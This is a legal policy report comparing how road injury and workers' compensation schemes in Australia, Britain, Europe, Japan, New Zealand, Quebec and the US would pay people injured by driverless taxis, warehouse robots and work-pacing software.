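The Commission listed several possible amendments and left the choice to the states. One was to replace "driving" with "operation", which would end the argument about whether an empty car has a driver but keep the fault requirement. Another was a deeming rule that would treat the company responsible for the driving system as at fault. If the rule applied to every crash, it would go further than parity with human-driven cars. Suncorp, an insurer, suggested treating the occupant as negligent, which would compensate the victim but assign fault to someone who may have been asleep. The Commission also listed the British solution, under which the vehicle's insurer pays first.

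### Costs for those who can control the risk

The ministers also agreed that the cost of a driving system's liability should fall on those who can best control the risk. This principle was new in 2019 and responded to a complaint from many of the organisations consulted. Vehicle owners fund the schemes through premiums or charges, usually paid at registration. If a scheme pays for an injury caused by a software fault and cannot reclaim the money, owners of ordinary cars subsidise the software's maker.

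The National Transport Commission was inconsistent about who controls the risk. In one place it expected this to be manufacturers, the companies responsible for driving systems, communication providers and infrastructure owners, not governments or vehicle owners. Elsewhere, when explaining what a fair distribution would mean, it also listed owners of conventional cars and taxpayers. Under the longer list, almost any funding arrangement would count as fair.

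Western Australia's insurer wanted a firmer rule that the companies responsible for driving systems, and their insurers, would pay for product failures. The Commission refused because others, such as a telecommunications provider, might be at fault. The Federal Chamber of Automotive Industries, which represents car makers, thought the public should share the cost because the public would gain so much from the technology. It also asked for a guarantee that reform would leave no company responsible for a driving system worse off. The Commission did not adopt that guarantee, but said its principles would put no greater burden on these companies than manufacturers already bore.

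Others wanted to hold the people inside the vehicle responsible. Allianz, another insurer, wanted anyone able to take control to keep a legal duty to do so in unusual conditions when that was reasonable. Maurice Blackburn thought whoever switched on the automated mode should be responsible for what followed. The Commission rejected both proposals for vehicles that drive without human monitoring. The ministers had already decided that in such vehicles the automated system is in control when engaged, and the company behind it is responsible.

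### Why recovery had to come first

Giving victims of driverless cars the same cover as other road victims conflicts with controlling costs unless the scheme can recover what it pays. The ministers therefore required a review of each scheme's right of recovery before any other step, including covering victims of driverless cars.

Insurers and regulators disagreed about whether existing law would let them recover injury costs from the companies liable for a driverless car crash. Most commercial insurers, including Allianz, Suncorp and Insurance Australia Group, were confident that it let them pursue a manufacturer. QBE said it would need a new statutory right against the company responsible for the driving system. Queensland's regulator feared that existing rights did not cover some of the parties who might be liable. Western Australia's state insurer reported that it recovered less than 1%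 of its costs from liable parties.

That figure probably makes recovery from software companies look worse than it would be. In an ordinary crash, the person at fault is usually a driver whom the scheme insures, so there is often nobody else to pursue. With a driving system, there would more often be a company outside the scheme to pursue. The insurer would still have to prove what went wrong, and would bear the cost until it did.

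Some amendments that help victims could also make it harder for insurers to recover what they pay out. Maurice Blackburn suggested that the scheme insure the driving system, or the company responsible for it, so that victims would have an insured wrongdoer to name. But an insurer generally cannot sue its own customer for a loss it agreed to cover. Queensland's scheme already had this problem. Its policy covered anyone whose wrongful act in respect of the vehicle caused the injury, while a separate section let the insurer recover from a manufacturer whose wrongful act produced a defect. The same company might fall under both provisions, and the National Transport Commission warned that this could prevent recovery.

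One alternative to suing was for the schemes to reclaim their costs from a compulsory reinsurance pool, financed by manufacturers and others who might contribute to a fault. The car industry body and the law firm Maurice Blackburn objected that companies sharing the risk would have less reason to make their own products safer. The Law Council answered that contributions could vary with each company's risk. The consultancy PwC thought the pool might have ranked as the best option if the Commission had scored it separately. The Commission set it aside as too complex for the short to medium term.

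Recovery also depended on reforms outside the insurance laws. Under planned safety rules, a company bringing a driving system to market would need a corporate presence in Australia, sound finances and insurance for injuries the system causes. It would also have to record who or what was in control before a crash. Insurers wanted a right to see those records. The Commission said the Privacy Act would let a company disclose personal information for a legal claim but not compel it to, so a company facing a recovery claim could refuse.

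The ministers approved all this without a cost estimate. The Commission had excluded financial questions from the review and left them to the schemes, treasuries and the financial regulator.

### The deadline that passed

When the ministers first considered the subject in 2016, they wanted any changes to state insurance laws finished by 2018. Under the 2019 plan, the states were to review their recovery rights by November of that year, settle detailed policy by November 2020 and pass legislation in late 2021.

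Transport ministers could not do this themselves, because treasurers control most of the schemes. The National Transport Commission referred the decision to the Board of Treasurers, which did not include the ministers responsible for the schemes in New South Wales and Victoria, the two most populous states. According to the Commission's undated project page, *Motor accident injury insurance and automated vehicles*, the treasurers had been asked to endorse the decision, and a group of their officials was still considering the options. The work on recovery, access for victims and insurers' data was still to come.

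In February 2022, after the deadline had passed, transport ministers agreed to develop a national automated vehicle safety law, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *2024–27 National Connected and Automated Vehicle (CAV) Action Plan*. The law would regulate the companies responsible for driving systems, and the insurance changes became tied to it. This makes some sense, since an insurer can recover money more easily once the law has identified a company to recover it from, but a delay to the safety law can also delay the insurance changes.

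At the end of 2024, the states were still working out governance, timeframes and approaches for the insurance changes, according to the Department of Infrastructure's *2024 Annual Progress Report*, published in November 2025. The report names no state that had amended its scheme, but it summarises a national plan rather than surveying state statutes, so a state could have acted alone without appearing in it.

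The May communiqué of the Infrastructure and Transport Ministers' Meeting (2026) covered freight, electric scooters and similar devices, and road safety, but had no item on automated vehicles. Information Age's *Tesla wants Australian robotaxi trials in 2027* (2026) reported that the federal government was still developing the safety law at the end of October. Tesla, arguing for a faster timetable, told a parliamentary inquiry that its own estimate for implementation was 2029.

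The delay has probably deprived few victims of compensation so far, because driverless taxis have not begun commercial service in Australia. They could begin before the law changes. Tesla has asked for permits to test on public roads in 2027, and Alphabet wants to bring Waymo to the country. New South Wales and Victoria already required organisations running trials to hold A$20 million of public liability insurance as well as the ordinary injury cover. But if a trial car in a state that still requires fault hits a pedestrian and nobody was careless, the pedestrian may have no claim under either policy.

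## Which road schemes pay without proof that a driver was careless?

If the empty taxi in the first test case hit the pedestrian in Berlin, Paris, Tokyo, Auckland or Montreal, the pedestrian would get compensation even though nobody had been careless. The same should be true in London once driverless taxis are running there.

Britain makes a car's insurer liable for accidents that the car causes while driving itself. Germany, France and Japan make whoever keeps or runs a vehicle liable for the harm it causes, however careful they were. New Zealand and Quebec pay injured people from a public fund and do not let them sue over the injury. New York and some other American states also pay basic benefits without proof of fault, but leave larger claims to the courts.

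The table applies each set of rules to the accident on the crossing, assuming that the operator and the pedestrian both did nothing wrong.

| Place | Who pays first | What the pedestrian must prove | Time limits | Limits on injury payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | The taxi's insurer | An insured, officially listed car caused the accident while driving itself | Three months to accept the claim or give reasons | None |
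| Germany | The keeper's insurer | The injury arose from the vehicle's operation | Three months to make an offer or give reasons | €10 million per accident |
| France | The insurer of the vehicle involved | The vehicle was involved in the accident | Eight months to make an offer | None |
| Japan | The compulsory insurer, then the operator | The injury arose from the car's operation | Small advance payments on request | Compulsory cover pays up to ¥1.2 million for an injury and ¥40 million for the worst disabilities; the operator owes the rest |
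| New Zealand | The public accident fund | An accident caused the injury | 21 days to decide a simple claim | 80% of lost earnings, up to a ceiling |
| Quebec | The public road injury fund | A motor vehicle caused the injury | Wage benefits run from the seventh day | 90% of lost net earnings, up to a ceiling |
| New York | The taxi's insurer | The injury arose from the vehicle's use | 30 days after proof of the claim | $50,000 in basic benefits |

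### Britain: the insurer pays and argues later

Section 2 of Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018) makes the motor insurer itself liable to pay, even if its customer was blameless, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself on a road or in another public place. A vehicle is driving itself if no one is controlling it and no one needs to monitor it. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective.

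This treats people injured by machines better than people injured by careful human drivers, because a British court would award the second group nothing. Australia's parity principle would forbid that difference.

The insurer's liability for death and injury is unlimited. Its liability for property damage is capped at the amount that every motor policy must cover, which rose to £1.2 million at the end of 2016. Section 2 does not cover damage to the taxi itself or to goods it is carrying for a fee.

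If the pedestrian stepped out without looking, a court would reduce the payment. That calculation normally weighs one person's carelessness against another's, so the Act tells the court to imagine that the victim is suing someone other than the insurer, and to treat the car's driving as the insurer's fault. In their 2022 joint report on automated vehicles, the Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission point out how complicated this is.

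The word "caused" may give more trouble, because the Act covers accidents that an automated vehicle only partly causes but does not define causing. The two commissions give the example of a driverless car that stops unexpectedly, after which a third car runs into the car behind the driverless one. If a court asked whether the driverless car had a good reason to stop, liability would again depend partly on fault. Most insurers wanted guidance so that they could price the risk, while many lawyers preferred to leave the question to the courts. The commissions decided that the Act was "good enough for now", and 38 of the 58 respondents to that question agreed. Stewarts Law, which acts for claimants, feared long and costly court battles for many victims. The crossing accident should not lead to such a dispute, because the taxi itself struck the pedestrian.

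### Altered and outdated software

Section 4 of the Act lets a motor policy exclude accidents that result directly from software alterations that the policy prohibits and that the insured person made or knew about. The policy can also exclude accidents that result from a failure to install an update that the insured person knew, or should have known, was safety-critical.

The exclusions apply only to people the policy insures. Suppose a private owner installs prohibited software to make the car more aggressive, and it swerves into a cyclist and then a wall. The owner may get nothing for their own injuries, but the insurer must pay the cyclist in full. It can then reclaim that money from the owner, as far as the policy allows. The same rules would apply if a fleet operator ignored a safety-critical update and the car hit a pedestrian.

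### What the insurer can recover

Once a judgment, an arbitration award or an enforceable agreement has fixed what the insurer owes the victim, section 5 makes anyone else who was liable to the victim liable to the insurer to the same extent. The insurer has two years to sue.

The insurer's right is only as good as the victim's own claim would have been. In the test case, the taxi's insurer would have to show that somebody was negligent or that the software was defective. The commissions listed difficulties with the Consumer Protection Act 1987, Britain's product liability statute. It may not cover over-the-air software updates, opaque algorithms make defects hard to prove, and producers have a defence if the science of the time could not have revealed the defect. The commissions still expected insurers and manufacturers to settle many of these disputes out of court.

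If the taxi company built its own software, the insurer would have to recover its payout from its own customer. It would probably raise the premium at the next renewal instead, so a company with a bad record would pay for its crashes without anyone proving a defect.

### Who holds the evidence

The Act sets no deadline for payment, but financial regulation gives an insurer three months to accept a claim or explain its refusal. To do that, the insurer has to know whether the software or a person was driving. An empty taxi was driving itself unless somebody was steering it remotely. If someone was in the driving seat, the victim's rights depend on the car's log. The insurer pays under section 2 if the software was driving, but the victim has to prove negligence if the person was.

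The commissions warned that systems on the market might miss low-energy collisions, including those with pedestrians and cyclists, so the log may not record the impact. They recommended recording when and where a driving system turns on or off, and keeping these records for 39 months. This covers the three years an adult usually has to sue for an injury, plus three months to find the data. Keeping the records would cost little, since the file would be plain text with around 5,000 entries a year.

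The Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, shows that the government was considering the 39-month rule and a duty to share data with insurers but had adopted neither. Hogan Lovells' *Insurance at the front line of automated vehicle regulation* calls the sharing duty a pivotal unresolved issue. Without that duty, insurers may have to get the data through consent clauses in their policies, which do not bind a software company that has not agreed to them.

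### Why London's first robotaxis fall outside section 2

Section 2 covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely and lawfully. According to Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), companies need this listing, vehicle approval, registration and a special order to join Britain's pilot scheme for vehicles without a safety driver.

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London's first robotaxi service on 3 September 2026, using cars licensed as private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must sit in the driving seat, be ready to intervene and stay legally responsible, even while the software drives (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). A car that needs such a driver does not count as self-driving under the Act, so a pedestrian it hits has to prove negligence, probably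 the driver's. But a driver who had half a second to correct the software's mistake may not have been negligent.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a fuller system, in which companies will apply to have their vehicles authorised. Part 5, which creates permits for driverless passenger services, came into force on 15 May 2026. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in July that much of the rest still depended on secondary legislation, and the government aims to finish implementing the Act in 2027 (*Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*). No operator in London had completed even the first stage of the permit process by early September, according to Popa. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) found that several American and Chinese cities had fully driverless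 passenger services but that no such service had launched in Europe. British courts are therefore unlikely to see a robotaxi claim under section 2 before 2027.

### Germany, France and Japan: liability for running a vehicle

German law has made the keeper of a motor vehicle liable for accidents since 1909. The keeper, or *Halter*, is the person who runs the vehicle at their own expense and decides how to use it. For a robotaxi, that would normally be the operating company. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper must compensate anyone injured in the vehicle's operation, on the principle that people who put a dangerous machine on the road for their own benefit should pay for the damage it does. This liability has never depended on a driver's mistake, so it still applies when the vehicle has no driver.

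The keeper can escape liability by proving force majeure, but German courts limit this defence to extraordinary events from outside the vehicle that the greatest care could not have averted. A software fault comes from inside the vehicle, so it does not qualify. The pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce the payment, although the law generally disregards it in children under ten.

When Germany allowed automated cars on its roads in 2017, it raised the cap on the keeper's liability for deaths and injuries caused by the automated function from €5 million to €10 million per accident. One pedestrian's losses would rarely reach €10 million, but those of a bus full of passengers might. To recover more than the cap, victims must prove negligence. A 2021 law allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas. It requires the keeper to appoint a technical supervisor, who can shut the vehicle down remotely,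 and to insure that person's liability too.

France's Badinter law of 5 July 1985 goes further, requiring only that a motor vehicle was "implicated" in the accident. French courts read this so widely that a vehicle can be implicated without having done anything abnormal. The driverless car that stops unexpectedly in the British commissions' example would probably be implicated in the collision behind it, whatever made it stop.

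Under the 1985 law, the driver and the keeper cannot plead force majeure or blame a third party. A pedestrian loses the right to compensation for an injury only through an inexcusable fault that was the sole cause of the accident. Victims under 16, over 70 or severely disabled keep it even then, unless they deliberately sought the harm. A driver's own fault, however, can reduce or cancel the driver's compensation. The owner of a private car who was reading while the software drove would therefore want to count as a passenger, but the law has no rule for that case.

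Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act of 1955 puts liability on the person who operates a car "for their own benefit", a test that looks at who controls the car's use and who gains from it. To avoid paying for an injury, the operator must prove three things together:

- the operator and the driver took due care
- the victim or some other outsider was at fault
- the car had no structural defect or malfunction

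The careful company in the test case could prove the first but not the second, because the pedestrian did nothing wrong. If the software failed to recognise a person at dusk, the company would also struggle to prove the third. The Act covers only death and injury, so someone whose bicycle is crushed by a robotaxi must rely on ordinary law to claim for it.

In all three countries, a later dispute between the insurer and the software's maker decides who bears the final cost. For a robotaxi this may matter little, since the operator is often the maker or has a contract with it. But a private owner is liable for software they did not write and cannot inspect. Unless the insurer can prove a defect, car owners bear the cost through their premiums.

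### New Zealand and Quebec: a fund and no lawsuit

New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation covers nearly all accidental injuries, on or off the road, to residents and tourists alike, though medical injuries follow stricter rules. The pedestrian would report the injury, usually through the doctor who treated it. Nobody would need to identify the taxi or find out whether a person or an AI system was driving it. The corporation has 21 days to decide a straightforward claim, and if it misses the legal deadline, the claim counts as accepted. For accepted claims, it pays for treatment and 80% of lost earnings up to a ceiling.

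In exchange, New Zealanders cannot sue anyone for compensation for an injury the scheme covers. They may still seek exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct, but a company that did every check would not have to pay these. The same limits would protect the maker of a defective driving system if the pedestrian sued.

Quebec's scheme, which began in 1978, covers only injuries from motor vehicles and pays regardless of fault. It bars all lawsuits over those injuries, including suits against people who had nothing to do with driving. In *Westmount v Rossy* (2012), a tree fell on a man's car and killed him, and his family sued the city for neglecting the tree. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he had died in a motor accident, so the family could claim from the scheme but could not sue. If a falling tree counts, it is hard to see how a court could exclude injuries caused by a car's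 faulty software, or let an injured pedestrian sue the company that wrote it.

Quebec's board can reclaim its payments from someone outside the province who was responsible for the crash. The board might therefore be able to pursue a foreign robotaxi company, but it would have to prove responsibility under ordinary law.

### American no-fault states

About a dozen American states have some form of no-fault motor insurance. In New York, the insurer of the vehicle that hit a pedestrian pays up to $50,000 in basic benefits, regardless of fault. These cover medical bills and 80% of lost earnings, up to $2,000 a month. Florida's compulsory cover is only $10,000, which could run out before a badly injured person left hospital.

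A victim can sue for pain and further losses only if the injury is serious enough. New York's definition includes any fracture, so a pedestrian with a broken leg could sue. But ordinary law governs the lawsuit, so the pedestrian must prove that a person or company was negligent or that the taxi was defective. In the test case, the pedestrian would easily receive the first $50,000 but might never receive the rest. This arrangement is worst for people with the most serious injuries, because basic benefits cover a smaller share of their losses.

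Most states, including Arizona and California, where Waymo started, have no such benefits. An injured pedestrian there depends on health insurance or cover under their own policy until somebody accepts liability.

### Hit by a driverless car that nobody can identify

A scheme built on insurance needs a back-up for uninsured or untraceable vehicles. Britain's is the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB), which motor insurers finance. According to MIB, an uninsured or hit-and-run driver hits someone every 20 minutes, and at least one person a day is hurt so badly that they will need lifelong care.

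Suppose the taxi does not detect the impact and drives on, and nobody sees its number plate. The Untraced Drivers Agreement between MIB and the transport secretary (MIB, 2017) applies only if the "person" alleged to be liable is unidentified. The bureau pays only if that person "would (had he been identified) have been liable to pay damages". If the operator was careful, neither the operator nor anyone else who ran the taxi would have been liable for negligence.

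The pedestrian could argue that the unidentified person is the taxi's insurer. An insurance company is a person in law, and if anyone had traced the taxi, its insurer would have owed the money under section 2. The bureau could answer that the agreement is about people who use vehicles, and that nobody can show that an unknown car was insured, on the government's list or driving itself. No court has decided the point, and the bureau would have respectable grounds for refusing.

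The gap is clearer when the car's owner is known but had not insured it. Section 2 then creates no claim against anyone, unless the owner is a public body exempt from insurance, so the bureau has no liability to take over. The two commissions recommended in 2022 that the government solve this before it authorised any self-driving vehicle, and everyone who responded on the point agreed. In December 2025 the Department for Transport was still working on it with the bureau. MIB's *What we're delivering in 2026* lists closing such gaps among the bureau's aims for the year. Fleet taxis should seldom be uninsured, since operators will need licences. Private cars are more likely to be the problem, because some owners will let a policy lapse or leave out the self-driving cover.

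Those victims might be able to sue the owner under an older rule. Since *Monk v Warbey* in 1935, English courts have let injured people sue an owner who allowed someone else to use a car without insurance. A victim could argue that a proper policy would have led to a section 2 payment, so the owner should pay them that amount. A court would have to extend the rule to a car that nobody was driving, and the owner would need enough money to pay.

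### Hacked cars

A hacker can make the victim's claim easier. If the hacker steers the car remotely, an individual is controlling it, so it is not driving itself and section 2 does not apply. But the hacker would certainly be liable and the police may never find them, which is close to the case the Untraced Drivers Agreement covers. The Court of Appeal held in *Hardy v Motor Insurers' Bureau* (1964) that the bureau must also pay for deliberate harm. The remaining doubt is whether someone steering a car from another country is "using" it on a British road.

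If the hacker instead corrupts the software and leaves the car to drive badly by itself, no individual is controlling it, so the car's insurer, if there is one, pays under section 2. The victim in the weakest position is therefore the one hit by an uninsured car whose software made a mistake, because there is no insurer to pay and no criminal caused the crash.

One successful hack could reach thousands of cars of the same model on the same day. *The Liability for Cybersecurity Breaches of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* discusses such mass hacking and the case for a national compensation body.

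Countries with keeper liability have less difficulty, because their back-up funds take over a liability that never depended on fault. Germany's fund for traffic victims pays people who have a claim against the keeper, owner or driver of a vehicle that nobody can trace. The keeper of an untraced robotaxi would have been liable however careful they were, so a pedestrian it injured qualifies. Hacking is more complicated, because a keeper is not liable if someone else uses the vehicle without the keeper's knowledge and the keeper's carelessness did not make that possible. The hacker is liable instead, and the fund covers deliberate harm that insurance excludes. France's guarantee fund pays for injuries from accidents involving an unidentified vehicle.

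In Japan, a government programme pays hit-and-run victims. In 2018, a study group at the transport ministry compared hacked cars with stolen ones. It concluded that the programme should also pay people injured by a hacked car when the owner had kept up the car's security and was therefore not liable.

Americans mostly depend on uninsured motorist cover, which drivers buy as part of their own car insurance. It treats a hit-and-run car as uninsured. The usual policy pays what the injured person is "legally entitled to recover" from the owner or operator of the other vehicle. Someone hit by a careful company's driverless car may be entitled to nothing from its owner or operator. They may have a claim against the maker if the software was defective, but the policy doesn't cover that claim unless the maker was also the owner or operator. People in households without a car often have no such policy,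 and many of them get around on foot.

### Claims against robotaxi companies

Some of the best-known claims against robotaxi companies come from California, where the injured person has to prove negligence or a defect. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped, then moved off and dragged her more than 20 feet because its system had not detected that she was underneath. Cruise settled with her for a reported $8 million to $12 million, according to *Robotaxi Lawsuits*, an October 2026 round-up of court and press reports by the entertainment site Baller Alert.

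Her case was unusually strong because the second movement was an obvious failure and the company was rich and under public pressure. Cruise also admitted submitting a false report about the crash to federal investigators, which is a good reason to give insurers the vehicle's data directly.

Jenifer Hanki's case is more typical of the disputes to come. She says she was cycling in a marked lane in San Francisco in February 2025 when a passenger in a stopped Waymo opened a door in front of her. She says she hit the door and was thrown into a second driverless Waymo that was moving into the lane. She is suing Waymo and its parent company, Alphabet, for negligence and strict product liability. She alleges that the system meant to warn passengers about approaching cyclists failed, but she has not yet proved any of her claims.

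In New Zealand or Quebec, she could have claimed for her treatment and lost earnings without proving any of it. In Germany, the car's keeper would probably be liable, because German courts count letting passengers out as part of a vehicle's operation. Her claim under section 2 in Britain would be less certain. A car that is stationary when its passenger opens a door may not have caused an accident "when driving itself", so she might have to show that the second taxi was partly the cause.

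Settlements keep much of this out of published court decisions. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes a similar settlement over a fatal 2023 crash, although the car was not a robotaxi and its system needs a human driver to supervise it. Arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a jury, may keep more claims out of court. In July 2026 the California Court of Appeal ruled in *Wilkins v Cruise* that Gino Wilkins, a passenger injured in a Cruise car, had to arbitrate his claim because he had accepted the terms of the company's app. Pedestrians and cyclists usually haven't accepted such terms, but a company could still argue that a pedestrian who has its app must arbitrate.

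## Does workers' compensation pay when a robot or an AI system injures a worker?

A warehouse worker crushed against a rack by a robot has a simpler claim than most people hit by driverless cars. In almost every American state, and in most other countries with workers' compensation, the scheme would pay even if the employer, the robot's maker and the worker's colleagues had all been careful. Britain has only a modest no-fault state benefit, and workers who want full compensation must prove that the employer was negligent or use a 1969 Act that sometimes treats a careful employer as negligent.

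Workers' compensation is also limited to employees, which excludes many people who take their orders from an app. It recognises physical injuries such as a crushed foot much more readily than the effects of a punishing schedule.

### What the worker has to prove

American statutes typically cover injuries that arise "out of and in the course of employment". "In the course of" concerns time, place and activity, so a worker on shift in the warehouse meets that condition. "Out of" concerns cause and requires that the job exposed the worker to whatever hurt them. Neither phrase requires a human operator, so a robot in an aisle where the employer sends people is a hazard of the job whether a colleague, a fixed program or a neural network controls it.

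In 2018 a robot at an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital, according to Lipscombe's UNC School of Law blog post *Do more robots really lead to fewer workplace accidents?* To qualify for workers' compensation, those workers would have had to show that they were exposed to the spray at work, but not why the robot hit the can.

Workers' compensation can also cover injuries from a robot the employer doesn't own. *Lawsuit says Arizona University Employee Struck, Hurt by Food Delivery Robot* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that a delivery robot injured a 73-year-old Arizona State University employee in 2023. If she was doing her job at the time, workers' compensation should cover her no matter who ran the robot.

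Some countries define the covered event more narrowly. In *Assessing Risks and Liabilities of AI-Powered Robots in the Workplace*, Faioli (2025) worries about insurance systems that, like Italy's, rely on a list of hazardous machines and activities. Such a list would probably include a warehouse robot but might omit an office assistant robot that seems harmless, and a worker injured by the office robot could face a dispute over whether their job was insured at all.

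### How often robots injure workers

The best evidence that schemes routinely pay these claims comes from Ohio. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) found 1,076 claims involving robots in the records of the state insurer, which covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. The claims cost $8.3 million, including money set aside for future payments. The paper's averages imply that roughly 1,000 claims cost something. The rest cost nothing because the workers had no medical treatment.

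Most of the injuries were minor. Half the claims cost $532 or less, while claims by six workers with permanent total disabilities made up nearly half of the total cost. The number of claims fell by 51% over the period.

Only 34 of the claims clearly involved autonomous or automatic robots, and 87% involved machines fixed in place, so the study provides little evidence of how often robots that plan their own movements hurt people. The cost totals also don't show how often employers contested claims.

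National figures cover only the worst injuries. American employers must report any amputation, loss of an eye or hospital admission to the federal safety regulator, OSHA, within 24 hours. Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, went through these severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022 and identified 77 robot accidents:

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
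|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

The true number is higher. *Severe Work-Related Injuries in the Oil and Gas Extraction Industry*, which used the same reports, notes that they exclude 22 of the 54 American states and territories because those places run their own safety programmes. The excluded states include Michigan and California, which both have large car factories.

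### Wanda Holbrook's case

Wanda Holbrook maintained welding robots at Ventra Ionia, a car parts factory in Michigan. In July 2015 she climbed over a wall into part of the assembly line to do maintenance. She was supposed to press a button that stopped the nearby robots and raised the walls, then enter through a door. A robot from the next section moved in, as programmed, and crushed her head.

Ventra paid her husband William workers' compensation until April 2016, then stopped, claiming she had been acting outside the scope of her employment. He complained to the state agency that June, and Ventra settled for $125,000, according to Judge Jarbou's opinion in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al* (2020), from the federal district court in western Michigan. State regulators proposed a $7,000 fine, and their inspectors said a lockout device could have halted the machine, according to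 CBS News' *Company faces fine over worker's death by robot*.

William Holbrook did not have to prove that Ventra was careless or that the robot had malfunctioned. But the company could still contest his claim by arguing that climbing the wall was not part of his wife's job. Employers could make the same argument about anyone who enters a robot's safety zone by an unapproved route, as many maintenance workers probably do when production is running late.

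The exclusive remedy rule prevented him from suing Ventra for negligence, so in March 2017 he sued six other defendants in *Holbrook v. Prodomax Automation Ltd. et al*. One robot maker left the case in 2019 because none of its machines were involved, according to the legal news service Law360. Ventra's parent company, Flex-N-Gate, argued that it was either separate from Ventra, and so not answerable for what Ventra's employees did, or the same company, and so covered by Ventra's immunity. Jarbou rejected this argument in November 2020, because Holbrook had since found evidence that Flex-N-Gate's own staff helped test and set up the equipment.

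Flex-N-Gate left the case ten months later on different grounds. The court held that the line's programming was a component of a product, so Michigan's product liability statute replaced the ordinary negligence claims. The estate accepted that Flex-N-Gate had neither made nor sold the line. That left Prodomax, which had designed and built it. Prodomax blamed Holbrook for misusing the line, but the court found the misuse foreseeable, mainly because the walls were easy to climb when they were down (Alexander and Stegmaier, two lawyers who represent companies, describe the ruling). More than six years after Holbrook died, no court had decided whether the line was defective.

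### People who take orders from an app

Workers' compensation usually covers only employees. Many platform workers, who get their jobs through an app, are classified as independent contractors. If an app sends a bicycle courier down a motorway slip road and a lorry hits them, the courier may have no claim to benefits, although an employee on the same errand would have one.

Contractors keep the right to sue, which employees lose. The law firm Plunkett Cooney discusses *Drob v SEK 15*, a Michigan case that depended on whether a woman working at a tavern was an employee or a contractor. But a contractor who sues has to show that a person was careless, which is hard if software chose the route.

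Courts usually decide whether someone is an employee by asking how much the company controls the work. Software that sets the route, price and time allowed is good evidence of control, so the more closely an app manages couriers, the stronger their claim to be employees. But an injured courier would have to litigate that point before receiving any compensation.

Several governments have legislated instead. Singapore's Platform Workers Act, in force since January 2025, requires ride-hailing and delivery platforms to provide the same level of injury compensation that employees get, without making the workers employees. California took a cheaper approach with Proposition 22, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in 2024. It treats most app-based drivers as contractors but makes companies buy at least $1 million of accident insurance for medical bills and lost income. Disability payments can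 stop after 104 weeks, even if the driver can never work again.

EU countries had to write the Platform Work Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive requires countries to presume that someone is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls them, unless the platform proves otherwise. The presumption does not apply in social security proceedings unless a country chooses to extend it. Many European countries run accident insurance as part of social security, so an injured courier could count as an employee when claiming holiday pay but not when claiming accident insurance.

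### Injuries from software that sets the pace

Software can also injure employees without any machine touching them. Lipscombe cites reporting that Amazon warehouses recorded 7.7 serious injuries per 100 employees in 2019, a third more than in 2016, and that the problem was worst at sites with robots. Workers at those sites had repetitive tasks and productivity targets more than double the old ones. The comparison is crude because warehouses with robots may differ in other ways. Amazon maintained that robots made the work safer.

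A worker whose shoulder fails after a year of working to a target set by software can normally claim workers' compensation, because American schemes cover injuries that build up gradually. The main obstacle is proving medically that the work caused the injury, since shoulders also fail for other reasons. The worker does not have to show that the target was unreasonable or find out how the software calculated it.

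Compensation is much harder to get for depression or anxiety without a physical injury. *Who Is Responsible for Workplace Injuries in the New and Dynamic Frontier of AI?* (Mpedi and Marwala, 2025) argues that constant monitoring by software is damaging workers' mental health, and that social insurance was designed for slips, falls and chemicals. It suggests that companies using automation should pay into an AI liability fund. It also says that nobody knows who is liable when an AI robot malfunctions. The paper's point about stress is stronger than this worry about liability, which is misplaced for physical injuries because workers' compensation doesn't depend on who was at fault.

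Some American states refuse claims for purely mental injury, and others set extra conditions. California requires work to be the predominant cause and generally excludes harm from lawful personnel decisions made in good faith. Suppose a program warns a picker every day that she is too slow, and she has a breakdown. Her employer would argue that the warnings were personnel decisions. A program can't act in good or bad faith, so a judge would presumably have to consider whether the managers who chose it and left it running acted in good faith.

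Since January 2025, New York has let workers in any occupation claim for mental injury caused by extraordinary work-related stress. This helps a cashier after an armed robbery, but it may not help a picker whose software sets the same demanding pace for everyone in the warehouse, because the employer can argue that such stress is ordinary there.

Other recent measures were meant to prevent the harm and offered injured workers no new benefits. The EU directive forbids platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on their workers or endanger their health. In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people.

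### Why injured workers look for someone else to sue

Benefits are much lower than court damages. A typical American scheme pays medical bills and about two-thirds of lost wages, up to a weekly maximum, and nothing for pain. Peter Hinterdobler, a robotics technician, is seeking $51 million from Tesla and the Japanese robot maker Fanuc, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. He says he was helping to dismantle a Fanuc robot at Tesla's California factory in 2023 when its arm struck him and knocked him unconscious. His medical bills had reached about $1 million. A court might award him less than he is seeking, but workers' compensation would not pay anything close to $51 million.

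Tesla asked the court to dismiss the claim against it, citing the exclusive remedy rule. Employers usually win that argument, even when they have behaved badly. According to *Workers’ Comp Exclusivity Proves Tough as Steel in Metalworker’s Death Case* (2026), a federal appeals court held that an employer kept its immunity even though it knew its machinery was dangerous, had previous safety violations and had not fixed the hazards.

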